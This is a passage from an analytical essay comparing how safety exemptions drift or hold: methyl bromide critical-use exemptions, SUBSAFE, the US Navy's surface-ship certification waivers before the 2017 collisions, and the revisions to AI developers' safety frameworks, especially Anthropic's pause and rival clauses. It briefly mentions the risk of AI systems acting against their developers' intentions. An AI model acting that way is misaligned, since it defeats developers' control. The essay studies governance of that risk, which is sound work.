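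Under a separate exemption, countries may use methyl bromide to treat traded goods for quarantine pests, and for certain treatments shortly before export, without a yearly nomination or a limit on the amount. Worldwide use for these purposes stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for much of the period in which US critical uses disappeared. This suggests that the review of critical uses made a difference, but the comparison is rough. Exporters often cannot switch to another treatment because the importing country requires methyl bromide.

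Requiring yearly requests does not always reduce the amount exempted either. Australia received exemptions for close to 30 tonnes of the fumigant a year for growing strawberry plants through most of the 2010s, because its growers had no substitute that met the plant-health requirements at an acceptable cost. Reviewers considered the request each year and kept finding that it met the test. An exemption can therefore last a long time without normalization of deviance, provided that someone outside the industry keeps checking the reasons for it.

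### Who has to act to keep an exemption alive

Exemptions expired automatically in all three systems, so automatic expiry cannot explain why the results differed so much. The systems differed more in who had to act to continue an exemption and what that person had to show.

| | Truck drivers' relief, 2020–2022 | Aircraft equipment | Methyl bromide critical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who renewed it | FMCSA, on its own authority | The airline once, for some items, then the FAA | All treaty members, after a government's request |
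| Who bore the cost of asking | Mostly FMCSA | The airline | Growers and their government |
| What renewal required | FMCSA's judgement that the relief was still necessary | A plan for the repair | Evidence that no feasible substitute existed, and research to find one |
| If nobody acted | The relief ended | The aircraft could not legally fly | Users received no new allowance |

The truckers' relief was the easiest to renew, because carriers did not have to ask for it and FMCSA needed only to issue a new notice. Ending it was a more obvious risk for the agency, because people would have blamed it if shops had run short of food. The risk from tired drivers was spread over many roads, and the agency had not measured it. Under those conditions, officials have good reason to renew an exemption even when they doubt that anyone still needs it.

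Falling need does not explain well why the trucking relief ended. The relief continued for months after its use for medical and sanitation supplies began to decline, because it was still being used for other loads. FMCSA ended it only after collecting data and requesting comments, of which it received more than 300. The pandemic was also easing by then, so it is hard to know whether the agency acted because of the review or because conditions had changed.

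An airline usually ends its own need for an exemption by making the repair, which is much of the reason the deadline works. A truck company could do nothing to end the pandemic, so a deadline gave it nothing useful to do. Growers had some control, since they could test substitutes for the fumigant, but they could not be sure of finding one. The aircraft rule limits the length of each exemption but not the total number, so an airline could make every repair on time and still have many broken items at once. Its managers therefore need to track the number of open repairs as well as the number of late ones.

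Making users apply again for an exemption discourages unnecessary requests, but it also burdens people with a real emergency. Officials dealing with a collapsed bridge have far less time for paperwork than a growers' association planning two seasons ahead. Governments that put end dates on waivers from AI rules face the same trade-off.

The methyl bromide system handles urgent cases separately. Under Decision IX/7, a country facing an emergency may use up to 20 tonnes after notifying the treaty's secretariat, without waiting for approval. Experts then judge the use against the normal criteria, and the members review it at their next meeting. The cap limits the damage if the country has misjudged the need. To use more, it has to go through the ordinary review.

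## The US Navy: submarine rules that held and surface-ship waivers that spread

Airlines, growers and trucking companies answer to an outside regulator, but the US Navy sets most of the safety rules for its own ships and decides when to waive them. Its submarine safety programme granted few waivers, but they became common for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, and within about three years nearly all of those ships were sailing with a lapsed training certification. In the summer of 2017, two of the destroyers collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died.

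### Thresher and a narrow set of rules

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators never established the exact cause. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and salt spray then shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice blocked the air system that should have forced water out of the ballast tanks.

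Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that testing did not delay the submarine. They found 14 percent substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Fifty years later, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) described the same two aims. Diagrams for each submarine mark which parts fall inside the "SUBSAFE boundary". Because the boundary is narrow, the Navy can be strict inside it without needing a waiver every time something unrelated breaks.

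Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies the design, materials, construction and testing. It accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld record or a pressure-test form with the worker's signature. Without such evidence, the Navy does not grant certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", in Sullivan's words. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine.

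Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan testified that the programme would not have prevented whatever sank it. Retired Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, says the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

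This is much better evidence than the shuttle's 24 safe flights. At one loss every three years, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those forty years, and the chance of one or none would have been about 1 in 40,000. Submarines were probably getting safer before 1963, so that average may be too high a benchmark. If the true rate had already fallen to one loss every six years, the chance would still have been only about 1 in 100, and at one every ten years, about 9 percent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation unless most of the improvement came before SUBSAFE. The record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE and how much from other changes in the same decades, such as better designs.

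### Three offices that can each say stop

SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three offices. A programme manager builds or maintains the submarine and answers for its cost and schedule. The technical authority owns the safety requirements. A separate safety and quality office audits everyone's compliance, including headquarters'.

If a part does not meet a requirement, the programme manager cannot accept it alone. An engineer with formal Navy authority over that subject must identify the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, after discussing it with the other two offices. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a programme manager needed approval from both the owner of the requirements and the office that checked compliance. Any waiver then becomes part of the submarine's permanent records.

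Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the whole file to a certifying official, with the technical authority and the safety office present. The programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office can each halt the process until someone resolves the problem, and the official must discuss dissenting opinions before signing. A second review follows the trials. Until a submarine is certified, the Navy limits how deep it may go and how it may manoeuvre. The Navy can therefore refuse a certificate without keeping the submarine in port, which probably makes refusing easier.

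Later repairs follow a similar procedure. When a shipyard opens up a certified system, the people who authorize, perform and check the work all sign for it, and the job stays open until they have restored the system to its certified condition. Sullivan did not mention an expiry date for waivers. SUBSAFE seems to have kept them rare by making them hard to get, whereas the aircraft repair deadlines limit how long an exception can last.

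The Board reported that SUBSAFE needed "minimal" waivers and that NASA's requirements were "more easily waived". It gave no SUBSAFE count to compare with the shuttle's 3,233 waivers.

When the technical authority finds that a requirement no longer makes sense, the Navy can change it for every submarine. The Navy made 37 changes to the original rules in their first 11 years, and has since redrawn the boundary as submarines have become better at recovering from floods. A steering group that includes admirals and senior engineers approves such changes. Changing a rule openly is slower than waiving it, but leaves fewer standing exceptions to track.

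### SUBSAFE drifted too

In 1984, after 21 years without losing a certified submarine, the Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE to check that people were still following it. The Navy did not set up the independent safety and quality office until September 1985. The office's auditors soon found discrepancies, and several certified components had also failed or malfunctioned. A senior review group, whose work became more urgent after the loss of Challenger, found complacency "fostered by past success", with people beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

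This is normalization of deviance in an organisation that investigators later held up as a model. Counting waivers might well have missed the problem, but the Navy audited the work itself and found it before a submarine sank.

The dates also complicate the case for independent auditors, because SUBSAFE built the first half of its safety record before it had a separate compliance office. Narrow scope, signed evidence and the memory of Thresher may explain much of that record. The auditors more plausibly deserve credit for stopping the decline once memories had faded.

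To keep those memories fresh, the Navy now requires staff to attend training each year. They watch a film about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while an instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. They also study Challenger. Nobody has measured how much the training helps, but it gives staff a vivid example of failure to weigh against years in which nothing went wrong.

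### Naval Reactors: long terms and written reasons

SUBSAFE borrowed some of its ideas from Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Energy Department organisation responsible for the reactors on American warships. By 2003 those reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out an accident rate higher than about one per 1,800 reactor-years.

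The organisation's director serves for at least eight years, long enough to deal with the results of waivers that a manager on a short posting would leave to a successor. The organisation also records the reasons for every technical requirement, so an engineer who receives a request for an exception can check whether the original danger still applies, even if the rule is decades old.

Leaders at Naval Reactors also ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management must look for the weak points itself. At NASA, managers usually took agreement in a meeting as a reason to go ahead.

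According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, Admiral Bowman, the director of Naval Reactors, told Congress that he learned of all safety issues as they happened. He credited this to one of the flattest organisational structures possible. He was describing his own organisation, but if his account is accurate, there were fewer layers of management in which structural secrecy could develop.

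### Destroyers with no time to train

American surface ships also need certifications, which cover the crew's skill at tasks from steering and navigation to missile defence. Experienced sailors from a training group watch the crew perform set exercises. Ships based in the United States have a period for this before they deploy. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), reported that the planned schedule set aside 26 percent of those ships' time for training, but none for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan. Crews in Japan trained between missions or during them, which they called training "on the margins".

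The Navy was short of ships. Its fleet had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, while the number deployed overseas stayed at about 100. Demand then rose sharply in the western Pacific, where the Seventh Fleet operates. The Seventh Fleet's cruisers and destroyers averaged 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016, according to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017).

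Two sets of figures show what happened to certifications:

| Date | Source | Share expired or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | U.S. Navy | 7% |
| January 2015 | Pendleton | 7% |
| 2016 | U.S. Navy | 38% |
| June 2017 | Pendleton | 37% |

The Navy published the share completed, 93 percent and then 62 percent, so its figures here are those shares subtracted from 100 percent. The two sources may not cover the same ships, but their figures are close. From these figures, most of the decline appears to have happened by the end of 2016, months before the first fatal collision.

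Eleven cruisers and destroyers with about 22 certifications each would have held roughly 240 in all. Of these, 37 percent had expired, which is about 90 in total, or eight per ship. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months. Eight of the eleven ships had let their seamanship certification lapse.

### A plan for every lapse

A Japan-based ship could keep operating after a certification expired if it had a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. In the plan, the captain explained why the ship could not recertify, what risks this created, how the crew would reduce them and when it would complete the certification. Senior officers then decided whether to send the ship. The Navy intended such lapses to be rare.

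The Navy's reviewers found that nearly all Japan-based ships had at least one expired certification and an accompanying plan, although the waiver was well designed on paper. The plans almost always listed lack of training time as the cause and rescheduled training as the remedy, but 84 training events were then cancelled because of operational demands. A ship that missed its new training date could continue under its plan, whereas an airline that misses a repair deadline must stop flying the aircraft.

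As with the shuttle's waivers, commanders could learn little from plans that almost every ship had. Refusing a plan had also become difficult, because keeping every ship with a lapse in port would have left the Navy with hardly any cruisers or destroyers to send from Japan while North Korea was testing missiles. The Navy could have enforced the rule much more easily in 2015, when the average ship had only one or two lapses to make up.

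It was also unclear who was accepting the risk. At a September 2017 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Navy Readiness* (2018), two admirals gave different answers about who approved the waivers. Admiral William Moran, the Navy's second most senior officer, said the Seventh Fleet commander ultimately decided. Rear Admiral Ronald Boxall, the director of surface warfare, said the surface force commander approved every plan. A 2010 Navy study had recommended that the service settle who had the final say, and Representative Joe Courtney said at the hearing that it still had not.

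Moran called the growth in waivers alarming and said the waivers were "not against the rules" but below an acceptable standard. Vaughan had made a similar point about NASA's managers.

Navy leaders arguably took a known risk rather than normalizing deviance. When GAO warned about overseas ships in 2015, the Defense Department replied that the Navy was "well aware" of the risks and had accepted them to keep more ships in the region. Pendleton told the House hearing that this looked like "a bad gamble, in retrospect".

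But the Department gave that answer when 7 percent of certifications had expired. Later approvals came ship by ship, and the Navy's own reviewers concluded that people had stopped recognising that their system for judging readiness no longer worked. Missions kept going well, which seemed to confirm the earlier decisions. In January 2018, the Navy told Congress that a second, strategic review had found that leaders "gradually accepted greater risk" (U.S. Navy, 2018). Most likely, the Navy knowingly took a risk at first and then lost track of how much it was risking.

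Unlike the O-ring warnings at NASA, this warning reached senior leaders. GAO published the numbers, and the Department agreed with its recommendations but by September 2017 had carried out only 1 of the 14 that Pendleton listed. GAO could count lapses and give advice, but it lacked the power of SUBSAFE's auditors to hold up a submarine's certification. The Navy found that no independent organisation oversaw the certification of the Japan-based ships.

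### How much the waivers had to do with the collisions

On 17 June 2017, USS Fitzgerald was crossing a busy sea lane at night. Its officers did not distinguish between two ships close together, and the team in its combat information centre, which tracks other vessels, did not know that the container ship ACX Crystal was nearby. Seven sailors died when Fitzgerald and ACX Crystal collided.

USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August, killing ten sailors. The McCain's captain had ordered the crew to split steering and engine control between two consoles. The crew moved steering to the other console by mistake and thought it had failed. They then slowed only one of the ship's two propeller shafts, which turned the ship further into the tanker's path. Three members of the bridge team were on loan from another ship. Records listed two of them as qualified from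 the day they arrived, although they had done nothing to requalify on the McCain.

According to USNI News' *Fleet Commanders Holding Firm Readiness Standards Surface Ships* (2019), Senator John McCain told a hearing that the USS John S. McCain's certifications had expired in six of ten key warfare areas and the USS Fitzgerald's in all ten. The waivers are a less obvious cause of the accidents than these figures suggest. Both ships held current certifications in navigation, as did two other ships that had accidents in the region that year, so a stricter rule on expired navigation certificates would not have stopped any of the four.

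The navigation test was poor because it did not check whether a crew could avoid other ships or whether the bridge and the combat information centre worked as a team. The Fitzgerald passed it in February 2017, even though assessors wrote comments about poor bridge communication beside most of the exercises. They left this pattern out of their summary.

The lapsed certifications could still have mattered. All four ships' surface warfare certifications had expired 9 to 17 months earlier, and the harder exercises for that certification require the two teams to work together. The same shortage of time affected every other kind of training. The waivers plausibly allowed crews to lose skills they needed, but the Navy would also have needed a better test to know which ships were dangerous.

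### Objections to the comparison

Two organisations are a small sample, and both were chosen after their safety records were known. The Columbia board looked for successful safety programmes, and reviewers studied the Japan-based ships because of the accidents. Neither group looked for organisations that had an independent technical authority and failed anyway.

The Board's third example has a little more evidence behind it. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre free of schedule and cost pressure, independently checks whether the US Air Force's rockets are ready to launch. The Board reported that 2.9 percent of launches with this check failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The gap is large, but the Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch.

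Money could also explain SUBSAFE's success. The Board called the programme "relatively immune to budget pressures", though Sullivan told Congress the same year that mandated staff cuts left him worried about its technical support. It had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300. For surface ships based in Japan, the Navy's reviewers found that direct funding was not a contributing factor, except for crew funding. Those ships mainly lacked time. A larger fleet would have given them more of it, so money matters, but more money alone would not have given anyone the power to refuse a mission.

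The Navy is also the only buyer of its submarines. It can reject an uncertified submarine without worrying that the builder will sell it to someone less careful, or that a rival navy will take its business. The surface fleet had the same advantage and still drifted from its rules, so having a single customer is not enough to prevent drift. It may still be necessary, and if so, SUBSAFE's rules would be very hard to apply to companies that compete.

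A better objection is that submarine technology is stable, though SUBSAFE has adapted to new classes of submarine and to computer-controlled steering. The larger difference is that SUBSAFE certifies steel, pipes and valves, while the surface certifications mostly cover people. A sound weld usually stays sound until the next inspection, but a trained crew loses members every year and forgets what it does not practise, so surface ships have to recertify regularly. Ships based in Japan must recertify every two years, which competes with their missions. AI models are more like the crews, because developers update or replace them every few months.

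SUBSAFE officials also usually have more time to decide. They make their decisions at a shipyard, where a week's delay costs money, while a fleet commander who needs a ship to track missiles may have only hours. SUBSAFE's record is good evidence that three offices can keep routine exceptions rare, but it is little evidence of how they would handle an urgent request.

Ships based in the United States are a closer comparison, since they belong to the same fleet and use similar equipment. Navy officials told GAO that, with few exceptions, those ships' crews were fully certified before deploying. The reviewers said other fleets had structural checks that the Japan-based ships lacked, because in Japan the same command prepared ships and sent them on missions. The comparison supports separating those jobs, although the ships in Japan also faced heavier demand. One of the four ships in the 2017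 accidents, USS Lake Champlain, was not based in Japan, so the checks elsewhere were not perfect.

### After the collisions

The Navy removed the Seventh Fleet's commander, and the Pacific Fleet's commander retired early. Professional Mariner reports that in September 2017 the head of the Navy told the Senate that the Pacific Fleet commander would now approve every waiver for an expired certification. The next month, the Navy cancelled all existing mitigation plans and began inspecting each Japan-based ship to see whether it was fit for sea. It also moved to give a separate command in Japan responsibility for training and certifying ships, so that the officers who needed ships for missions would no longer judge their readiness.

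Sending every request to one senior admiral makes waivers harder to get and makes clear who accepts the risk. In February 2019 Admiral John Aquilino, who had taken over the Pacific Fleet, told Congress that there were "no more waivers unless granted by me". The U.S. Navy's account of the reforms describes a weaker rule, under which operating outside the surface force's guidance requires *notifying* a four-star fleet commander. If the admiral is only notified, the ship can go ahead unless he intervenes, which shifts the burden back from the person who wants the waiver to the person who objects.

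The reforms had not solved the training problem by February 2020. The Defense Department's inspector general reported deficiencies in as many as nine of twelve destroyers, according to Seapower. These were training gaps, not necessarily waivers, so the Navy may have controlled its exceptions while crews still lacked practice. Congress was also watching closely. That month, two House Armed Services Committee subcommittees jointly held their fifth hearing since 2017 on the Pacific accidents. Three years of compliance under that much attention doesn't show whether a rule would last through two decades in which nothing went wrong, the test SUBSAFE faced in 1984.

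## AI companies' safety frameworks: from an emergency clause to a competitor clause

The Navy can refuse an uncertified submarine, but an AI company has no single customer with that power over its products. The company writes its own safety restrictions, judges whether it has met them, and may lose customers to a rival if it delays a release until it does. Since 2023 the leading developers have published frameworks that set out which protections a model needs before they train or release it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

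Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began as a set of rules that required the company to have stronger protections in place if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Every version has also dealt with the possibility that Anthropic might not hold itself to the full standard. The company keeps old versions online, so anyone can follow how that part changed.

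### The emergency clause of 2023

In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with scaling, which means making models more capable. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Under the exception, Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

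This clause resembles the exception a hospital might want for its defensive AI, but it applied to a whole company. It set a demanding trigger, gave outsiders a role and called for a public account afterwards. It did not limit which restrictions Anthropic could loosen or for how long. It also did not say who would decide, although it appeared under the procedure for updating the policy. That procedure required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company.

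Ordinary competition did not count as an emergency. Anthropic said in a footnote that it would measure a model's danger against a world without other companies' models, so a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

### A footnote about rivals

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated October 2024, includes an exception in a footnote. It applies if another developer will "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent protections, and so poses a serious risk to the world. The exception does not mention an extreme emergency or a rogue state. Anthropic writes that its own added risk would be small in that case, and that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

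Under the 2024 footnote, a well-meaning competitor with weaker protections could trigger the exception, even before its model existed. In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to help stop a catastrophe, but now loosening them did not have to help anyone, provided it did little extra harm. Anthropic no longer had to consult the government first, but it promised to press the government for regulation. It also now had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own.

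Anthropic had promised to record differences between versions in a change log. In the October 2024 log, it listed eleven changes that it called the most notable, and the new footnote was not among them. Readers would have had to compare the two texts to notice that the exception had widened.

### Version 3.0 and the missing scenario

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that wording.

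Version 3.0 has two lists of protections. Anthropic plans to carry out the first list regardless of what its rivals do. That list includes keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, known as ASL-3, which allow exemptions for vetted users. The second list contains recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to resist well-resourced thieves. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

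An appendix describes three situations in which rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more:

1. Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has the lead.
2. Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
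3. A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list omits the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. The 2024 footnote would have let Anthropic lower its protections in this situation as an exception. Under version 3.0 Anthropic needs no exception, because it has no duty to delay. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could lower if competitors did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if competitors adopt strong protections too.

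This also moves the burden of proof. Anthropic used to need a reason to believe that a rival was dangerous before it could do less, but now it doesn't have to do more unless there is "clear evidence" that no rival is close or "strong evidence" that they are all safe. Companies keep much of their safety work secret, so such evidence will often be hard to get.

Version 3.0 improved one part of the procedure. Anthropic may still go ahead when it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, partly on the grounds that rivals would pose much the same risk even without Anthropic. But it must then publish its reasoning, including a comparison with competitors and an account of its efforts to get governments to act. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, normally approve risk reports. When the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board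 and the Trust must approve the report too.

However, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The Trust can therefore block a particular use of the argument about rivals, but the policy doesn't let it block a rewrite that makes the argument unnecessary.

### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. On 2 December 2026, its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current.

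All four revisions kept the three scenarios. Readers of version 3.0 had asked about pausing, and in April Anthropic added what it described as a clarification that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even outside the three scenarios. This statement indicates the company's intentions but does not bind it.

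The revisions expanded outside oversight but reduced staff access to full risk reports. Since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped sending fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, because it wanted to limit very sensitive information to fewer people as the company grew. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but fewer people can now notice when a summary omits the worrying part, as happened with the O-ring charts at NASA.

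### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word it

The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic's two main rivals also take competitors' safeguards into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has produced or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is much looser. It presents its protections as recommendations for the industry, and Google DeepMind's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

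| Framework | What triggers the provision | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Board, after consulting the Trust and government | Its case, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent protections | Board, after consulting the Trust | The overall risk, including its own |
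| Anthropic, 2026 | High industry-wide risk, and a decision to proceed partly because of rivals | Board and Trust, if the argument is a major one | Comparison with rivals, benefits, efforts to get regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A confirmed dangerous model from a rival without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The adjustment, and support for the claim that it remains more protective |
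| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers not adopting similar protections | Not specified for this provision | Not specified for this provision |

Anthropic seems never to have used its exception before rewriting it. In February 2026 it said it was preparing for a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, and added that this situation "has not yet arisen". The July version repeats that sentence. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026, the chapter on the danger that models act against their developers' intentions also focuses on Anthropic's own models. It rests on eight claims, such as that the expected harm from known problems is low, and none of them is about what rivals are doing.

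OpenAI has to announce any use of its provision, so outsiders could count the uses. They couldn't do this for Google DeepMind, because its wording allows the company to do less than its framework describes without declaring an exception.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause commitment

In a post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. One was that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

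Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections needed for more capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

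Anthropic considered keeping the pause commitment on paper while defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. NASA did weaken its standard in a similar way when it declared foam loss acceptable at whatever level earlier missions had survived.

Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive protections or even a pause. Some hospital staff may have entered false data to avoid hard stops for much the same reason.

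A later event fits this explanation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models. A document published a day earlier had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold. A company that feared a compulsory pause might well have waited for firmer evidence. But AI had also advanced a great deal by November, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to be candid, so the declaration is weak evidence that the new policy made Anthropic more open.

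### What GovAI's authors and other critics made of it

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the footnote to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, as it did. They prefer the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

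They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

They still think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that the pause commitment is gone, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but justifies release anyway would not get the same reaction. Another worry is that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

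Some critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding, although a footnote had made it conditional since 2024. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct this impression. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the problem.

The Navy's submarine programme suggests a fourth course, missing from the comparison of three. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment, with a narrow exception that only someone outside the chief executive's control could grant. The competitive pressure would have remained, but the company would have had to ask permission each time it wanted to use the exception. Version 3.0 also leaves a temptation to understate added risk, because Anthropic can justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals.

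### When a rival's carelessness is a good excuse

The argument that one more unsafe model adds little risk is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If one capable model already freely helps a terrorist with a biological weapon, a second unguarded model adds little risk, because the terrorist needs only one. Hugging Face's staff, who had a good purpose, likewise needed only one model that would read their attack logs.

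It is different when the danger is that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, because each badly controlled system can do harm by itself. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster in this way. The chance of at least one disaster is then:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 percent

If one developer stops, this falls to about 3.9 percent. That developer has removed almost all of its own 1 percent, and the carelessness of the other four did not reduce its contribution.

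Anthropic would reply that a company at the frontier also makes its rivals safer. In this example, the fifth developer would break even by continuing if its influence cut each rival's risk by about a quarter, from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this influence a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies usually became more interested in the practice afterward. There is also some public evidence of influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. But the argument depends on the size of the effect, which nobody has measured.

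The 2024 footnote applied to every threshold, including the one for AI that speeds up AI research. It would have been easier to defend if it had covered only misuse that other models already made easy.

### Learning or normalization?

Anthropic's nine versions are enough for a rough attempt at the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, of whether revisions follow safety information or competitors' moves. Besides the two signs of normalization they predicted, in permissive language and entrenched provisions about competitors, they named a sign of learning, which is that companies qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds. The paper leaves this analysis to future work. These are some of the main changes:

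| Date | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Time between full tests goes from three months to six | Looser | Teams had to rush |
| October 2024 | Rivals' conduct can justify lower protections | Looser | Its own added risk would be small |
| March 2025 | Drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance, but adds new thresholds | Mixed | The promise added needless complexity |
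| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Looser | The relevant threats do not depend on them |
| February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment | Looser | Rivals, politics, unclear tests |
| February 2026 | Adds regular risk reports | Stricter | More transparency and accountability |
| April 2026 | Trust can demand outside review | Stricter | None in the change log |
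| May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new biological weapons | Mixed | Closer fit to the real threat |
| July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research | Looser | Meant to capture runaway acceleration |

Both predictions for normalization came true. The language on pausing became more permissive. Competitors were explicitly excluded in 2023, then appeared in a footnote in 2024 and in the introduction and an appendix in 2026. Yet only two of the changes in the table rest mainly or partly on what rivals might do, and in February 2026 Anthropic was responding to competition it expected rather than to a rival's actions.

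Several changes came when Anthropic had just missed a rule or was about to face one, which the test does not take into account. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late and then doubled the interval between rounds. In one area, its tests had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for, and the new version of the policy dropped the fixed margin. It excluded more insiders from its security standard in the month it first had to apply that standard. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had passed an earlier threshold for AI research, originally defined as replacing an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold two weeks later.

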